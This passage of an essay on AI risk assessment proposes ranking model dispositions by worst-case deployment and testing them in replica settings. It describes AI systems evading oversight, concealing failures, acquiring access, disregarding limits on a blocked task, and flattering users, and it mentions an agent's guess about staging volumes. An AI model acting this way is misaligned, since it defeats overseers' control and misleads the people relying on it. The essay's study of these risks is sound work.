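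Most bad habits, such as the PocketOS agent's guess about staging volumes, don't depend on what anyone has written in a risk assessment. But dispositions to acquire access, evade oversight or conceal failures need a rating that goes with the model wherever it runs. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe (2024) similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

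*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns issues beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Guessing and flattery need mostly downstream assessment, because their harm depends heavily on who is relying on the answer. Concealment needs upstream assessment first, because it can invalidate downstream assessment.

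None of this justifies returning to a ranking of subjects from biology down to film trivia, because a model that hides its faults is a problem in all of them.

### A combined procedure

A developer could rank dispositions by the harm each would do in its worst plausible position, measure each disposition in that position, and leave deployers to assess their own cases. In the invented table, the highest score for flattery is 50,000, in the ministerial adviser, and the highest for disregard of limits is 1,000, in the infrastructure agent, so the developer would work on flattery first.

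Assessors would then test each disposition in a safe copy of that position. To test for flattery, they would give the model matched requests that imply opposite views. To test for disregard of limits, they could build a replica of a plant's control system and assign a legitimate task whose permitted route is blocked. Testing in position matters because a model can avoid risk in one domain and seek it in another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) warns that such a model's average isn't enough to justify using it in an unfamiliar setting.

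The plant's operator would combine the measured rate with its own figures for checks and harm. Unlike the developer, it would rank disregard of limits first. The two rankings are compatible because the developer is choosing what to fix in a model for everyone, while the operator is choosing what to guard against at one plant.

The operator can't assume that another company's catch rate will apply to its own deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three models under four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users verify the answers raised one model to the top score for doing so but had no measurable effect on another. None of the 11 benchmarks in their main audit scored this kind of help. The operator therefore needs to retest a safeguard whenever the supplier replaces the model or anyone changes the affordances.

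Stix and colleagues want reassessment at set intervals too, and the interval matters. Suppose a position changes in some important way twice a year on average, at random times, and nobody notices until the next review. With changes at rate λ and reviews every T months, the assessment is out of date for a share of the time equal to

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The figure is about 57% with yearly reviews and about 21% with quarterly reviews. Reviews triggered by changes would do better, but only when somebody reports the change.

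Assessing agents by position could take considerable staff time. Officials told the National Research Council that assessing the vulnerability of one infrastructure site took 40 hours on average. If an agent took as long, a company with 200 agents would need 8,000 hours for one round, or a year's work for four to five people. Quarterly reviews would take about 18 people. The company would have to concentrate on the positions that matter most. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a register that sorts agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. A bot that suggests meeting times would get a few minutes, while an agent that moves money would get a full review.

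A company can also make the assessment smaller. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, companies usually get an agent approved by restricting its actions until they fit a traditional assessment. They could also approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent as a whole, but then somebody has to read the plans. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company can prevent irreversible harm only by making the harmful action impossible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action in time, which is not always true. Still, removing a delete command that the task doesn't need takes less work than running thousands of tests to show that an agent will rarely misuse it.

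The procedure depends heavily on which positions count as plausible. If any imaginable position counts, every disposition has the same worst position, one with access to nuclear weapons, and the ranking becomes useless. A developer could limit the search to positions where its customers use the model or that its terms allow, but it would then have a commercial reason to overlook the alarming ones.

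Focusing on the position where each conversation does the most harm can also lead a developer to overlook a larger total elsewhere. If flattery did $1 of expected harm per companion chat, a billion chats a year would do $1 billion. A ministerial adviser consulted 200 times, at $50,000 of expected harm per consultation, would do $10 million. A developer that looks only at the worst case and ignores volume will therefore test for flattery in the wrong place.

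The scores are rough. The National Research Council criticised an example in which a vulnerability index went from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, which officials described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. If each figure could be wrong by 20%, their true order might be reversed. Scores for AI dispositions deserve even less trust, and an assessor might do better to round them to powers of ten. Flattery's 50,000 would stay ahead of 1,000 if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten, but not if the first were ten times too high and the second ten times too low.

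Small companies would struggle most with this assessment, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests they will need shared infrastructure for some of it. PocketOS's founder would have described his token wrongly, but Railway could have listed the commands each token allows.
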